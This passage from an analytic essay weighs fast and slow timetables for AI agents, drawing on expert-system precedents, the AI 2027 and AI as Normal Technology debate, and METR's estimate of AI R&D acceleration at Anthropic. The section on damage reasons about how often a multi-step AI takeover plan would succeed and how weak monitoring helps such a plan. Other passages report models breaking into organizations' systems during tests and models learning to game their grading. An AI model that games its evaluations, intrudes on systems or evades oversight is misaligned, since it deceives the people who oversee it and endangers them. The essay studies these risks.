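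Updates also limit what Waymo's safety record can show. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Because the 82% figure is an average over many versions, it is good evidence that Waymo can build a safe driver for city streets but weaker evidence about the latest release.

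A shared update can also spread a mistake. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make their errors separately. Customers of a language model also share its weaknesses, so a flaw that would once have been confined to one firm's expert system can now affect thousands of firms at once.

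## What the precedents imply for fast and slow AI scenarios

Many of the obstacles that held back MYCIN and Watson also face language-model agents, and some people infer that agents will change the world slowly. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Expert systems and Watson gave impressive demonstrations, but their deployment was slow or failed.
2. The main cause was unreliability outside the tests.
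3. Language-model agents are unreliable too.
4. A system has large effects only after people trust it with important work, and they don't trust unreliable systems.

*Conclusion:* the large effects of agents will come slowly, probably over decades.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known case for a slow timetable is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them each take time. They cite a hospital tool from Epic that was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan's slides for a talk of the same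 name list the gap between capability and reliability as one reason why testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

*LLM hype brings memories of IBM Watson* (Reiter, 2023) recalls a Watson demonstration for oil and gas executives. One of them said it was all very impressive, but he didn't see how Watson would help him run his platforms and refineries. Nobody from IBM replied. Reiter saw the same slogans and artificial demonstrations in the selling of language models, although he thought the new technology was much more powerful. Senator draws a parallel with expert systems and adds a reason, unrelated to errors, why their effects were slow. The programs often dealt with only a small part of a professional's job. If diagnosis takes a tenth of a doctor's day, a perfect diagnostic program saves at most a tenth of the day.

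None of these writers makes the whole argument. Reiter warns about marketing and gives no timetable. Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, in a slow return to realism, or in a technology that meets its promises and transforms the world. He doesn't rule out the last outcome for language models. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on obstacles outside the technology. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", because laws, organizations and habits change slowly. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it.

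Their version is stronger than the numbered one, because it is doubtful that unreliability was the main cause of the old failures. Most of the short-lived systems in Gill's survey had met their technical targets, and MYCIN ended because it lacked money, suitable computers and willing users. If the old systems spread slowly for many reasons, a more reliable model would remove only some of them. In that case, measurements of agents' reliability are also less useful for predicting how quickly agents will have effects.

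### AI 2027 and the laboratory

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs a research group called the AI Futures Project, co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, which appeared two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), the scenario has AI agents outdo people at virtually every task within two years, while the United States and China race each other, using espionage and building up arms. In one of its two endings, AI takes control from people. Events move this fast because the leading company uses AI to automate AI research, so each model helps build a better one.

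The two groups later wrote a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and agreed on more than they had expected. Both sides say that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. Until then, they say, industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that the machines are reliable enough. Neither side would be very surprised if an AI in late 2029 still couldn't dependably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They attribute this to the long tail of rare errors, in which a system that does well on average can still behave far worse than any person would.

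*AI 2027* largely accepts that unreliable systems spread slowly, but it expects developers to fix the unreliability, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. MYCIN and Watson can't settle the disagreement, because both projects ended before anyone found out how much more work they needed.

The *AI 2027* side can also argue that an AI company can use an unreliable agent more easily than a hospital can. The company doesn't need a hospital's consent to use an agent on its own research. A failed attempt wastes computing time but doesn't harm a patient, and many experiments give a result within hours or days. A medical adviser that was right 20% of the time would be useless, but an agent that finds a real improvement to a piece of training software in only 20% of its attempts could be useful if an automatic test can recognize the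 improvement. Ten independent attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success, and twenty would give almost 99%.

Repeated attempts help only when a test can distinguish good results from bad ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. An agent can propose any number of research questions, but somebody still has to judge which ones are worth asking.

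Speeding up one part of research also has a limited effect if the rest takes as long as before. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, has analysed this limit for programming, though he was giving a personal view and some of his colleagues disagree. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on work that can't be sped up, even instant coding would at most double their output. The fast scenario therefore requires AI to do nearly all of the research, including the judgement.

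### METR's evidence from Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

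Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Using models from every developer gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Ten years of progress at the old pace would take five years at twice the pace, nearly eight at 1.3 times and a little over three at three times.

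METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace has doubled and the guess is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help.

Within a year or two, agents that still fail unpredictably seem to have sped up research at one of the companies that build them. A hospital would have needed most of that time to approve a trial. This suggests that a system can have large effects before it is reliable.

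A one-time doubling in the pace of AI development would bring later advances sooner, but it is much weaker evidence for a runaway process like the one in *AI 2027*, which needs the pace to keep rising. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

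The scores also measure capability on tasks with clear answers. In the Princeton study, accuracy had risen faster than reliability, so twice the progress on benchmarks does not necessarily mean twice the progress in making agents reliable.

Outsiders can't check the central estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers, and METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment and was willing to criticize the company in public. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning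 threshold for automated research.

### PUFF and the trouble with famous failures

MYCIN and Watson are well known because they seemed very important but led to little. Anyone who reasons from such cases is therefore using a sample selected for disappointing results.

PUFF, the lung program built on MYCIN's inference engine, belongs in the same sample. Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco put it into routine use in 1979. By 1983 it was interpreting tests for about ten patients a day and had handled more than 4,000 cases, according to *PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983). A lung specialist checked every report and accepted about 85% without changes. Most of the others needed only a sentence comparing the results with the patient's previous visit, which PUFF could not represent.

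PUFF and MYCIN used the same engine, so their different outcomes must be due mostly to the task and the setting. All the measurements PUFF needed were already in a computer, so nobody had to type in answers. The doctors phrased their reports in much the same way each time and were glad not to have to dictate them. The hospital's own programmers could maintain the program once the developers had rewritten it in BASIC, a simple and common language. Aikins and colleagues also note that checking a report took a doctor less time than writing one. That isn't true of every task people give to agents.

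A crude calculation shows how much the choice of cases matters. Laplace's rule for estimating a chance from a few trials divides the number of failures plus one by the number of trials plus two. Counting only MYCIN and Watson, both failures, gives a 75% chance that the next system will fail. Adding two successes, PUFF and XCON, lowers it to 50%. Neither estimate is reliable, because nobody chose these systems at random and they differ in nearly every important way. The same objection applies to an argument from MYCIN and Watson alone.

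Successes are also easier to overlook. Senator points out that rule-based processing became a feature of databases from Oracle and other companies. The technique survived there, but few people would think to count it as an expert system.

Some recent systems have done well too. Waymo's taxis have a good record on city streets, and clinicians in Nairobi use a language model that has improved their recorded decisions. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) calculates that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. The expert-systems market, by contrast, grew to only about a tenth of the size predicted in a well-known forecast.

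Narayanan and Kapoor respond to figures like these that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may take years to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both figures are now old. Revenue is also harder to dismiss than a count of users, because it keeps growing only if customers keep paying, though it doesn't show how much their work has changed.

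PUFF worked, which is evidence against the claim that impressive AI fails. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI's large effects come slowly, because it changed only one laboratory. XCON was worth a great deal to Digital but little to anyone else. These old successes were narrow, so they can't show how quickly a general system would spread.

### Techniques that failed before they worked

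Artificial intelligence researchers have a long record of succeeding with different methods where earlier ones failed. Senator mentions a 1966 report that judged machine translation a failure, and a 1969 proof by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert that perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, could not compute some elementary functions. Researchers largely abandoned that approach. People now use machine translation every day, and language models are neural networks with many layers, whereas those perceptrons had one.

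A forecast of neural networks' future based on the perceptron would therefore have been wrong about what they could do, but it would have looked right for a long time. The breakthrough in computer vision that made neural networks dominant came in 2012, 43 years after the proof. It took a change of method, more data and faster computers, and nobody in 1969 could have predicted the date from the perceptron's failure.

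Language models differ from MYCIN at least as much as modern neural networks differ from perceptrons, so the failure of hand-written rules to handle cholera is very weak evidence of whether a trained network will handle it. Hospitals have changed less than AI has. The precedents are therefore more useful for forecasting how organizations will respond to a new system than for forecasting how good the system will become.

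*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that they infer from AI's gradual impacts that it is continuous with past technologies, and from this continuity that it is normal. Impacts might be gradual only at first. The paper concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

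I would expect a different answer from each set of past cases: disappointment from expert systems, slow but enormous change from electricity.

Neither set of precedents includes a technology that does a growing share of the research on its own successors, so choosing between them requires arguments about how AI works as well as history.

### Damage from unreliable systems

An unreliable system can still do harm, even if its unreliability delays useful work. The argument from precedent depends on the assumption that a system has effects only after careful people decide to trust it. MYCIN fit that assumption, but AI agents can act without that trust, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into real organizations' systems during tests.

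Some users also don't mind frequent failure. A hospital can't accept an agent that succeeds 1% of the time, but a criminal who uses it against 1,000 targets can expect about ten successes and may lose almost nothing from the failed attempts.

Companies may also deploy agents carelessly. Senator worries that competition could lead AI companies to release applications before they understand the risks, causing a disaster with a major loss of money or life. He expects heavy regulation and a collapse in funding would follow. Neither a fast nor a slow timetable describes this case well, because the harm would come quickly and the benefits slowly.

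Unreliability gives some protection against an AI takeover. If a plan has 50 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and a single failure ruins it, the plan works only about 8% of the time, and a failed attempt might alert people to the danger. The protection shrinks if the AI can notice its mistakes and try again, or if nobody is watching. It also shrinks as models improve, because the same plan works about 60% of the time when each step has a 99% chance of success.

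*AI 2027* and its critics agree in a joint statement that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it may not behave as its developers intended, and should not let current systems control anything critical on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". A slow timetable depends partly on people continuing to withhold control from AI, and the failures of MYCIN and Watson don't guarantee that they will.

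### How the positions have moved

After publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-author Thomas at first moved their forecasts later. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively at publication, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 by the time of the joint statement.

The two groups agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That expectation already looks dated. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean community certified it. Alpöge guided the approach, but the result still comes close to independent discovery by AI. The groups also expected AI to keep failing at mundane tasks, and that has held up better.

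Narayanan and Kapoor now give more attention to AI that improves itself. In 2025 they said they hardly discussed it because it would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. They admitted in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did begin to improve itself. In November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organization, they put measuring progress towards self-improving AI first on their agenda. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

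Kapoor and colleagues still maintain that people and organizations will set the pace, but they treat slowness as a problem to work on as well as a forecast. Clinical trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery, so they want to know whether regulators could make the trials faster. Reducing such delays would bring the benefits sooner and make the old precedents a poorer guide.

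According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents can now finish some software tasks that take a person days, but doing well on those tasks doesn't show that an assistant can run someone's errands without supervision.

Others have become more alarmed. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a Hinton Lectures audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

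On this view, some of the unreliability that slows adoption is also dangerous. A model that games its tests will look more dependable than it is, so people may trust it with important work too early. Watson for Oncology's buyers also trusted a system more than the evidence justified, but the misleading evidence did not come from Watson itself.
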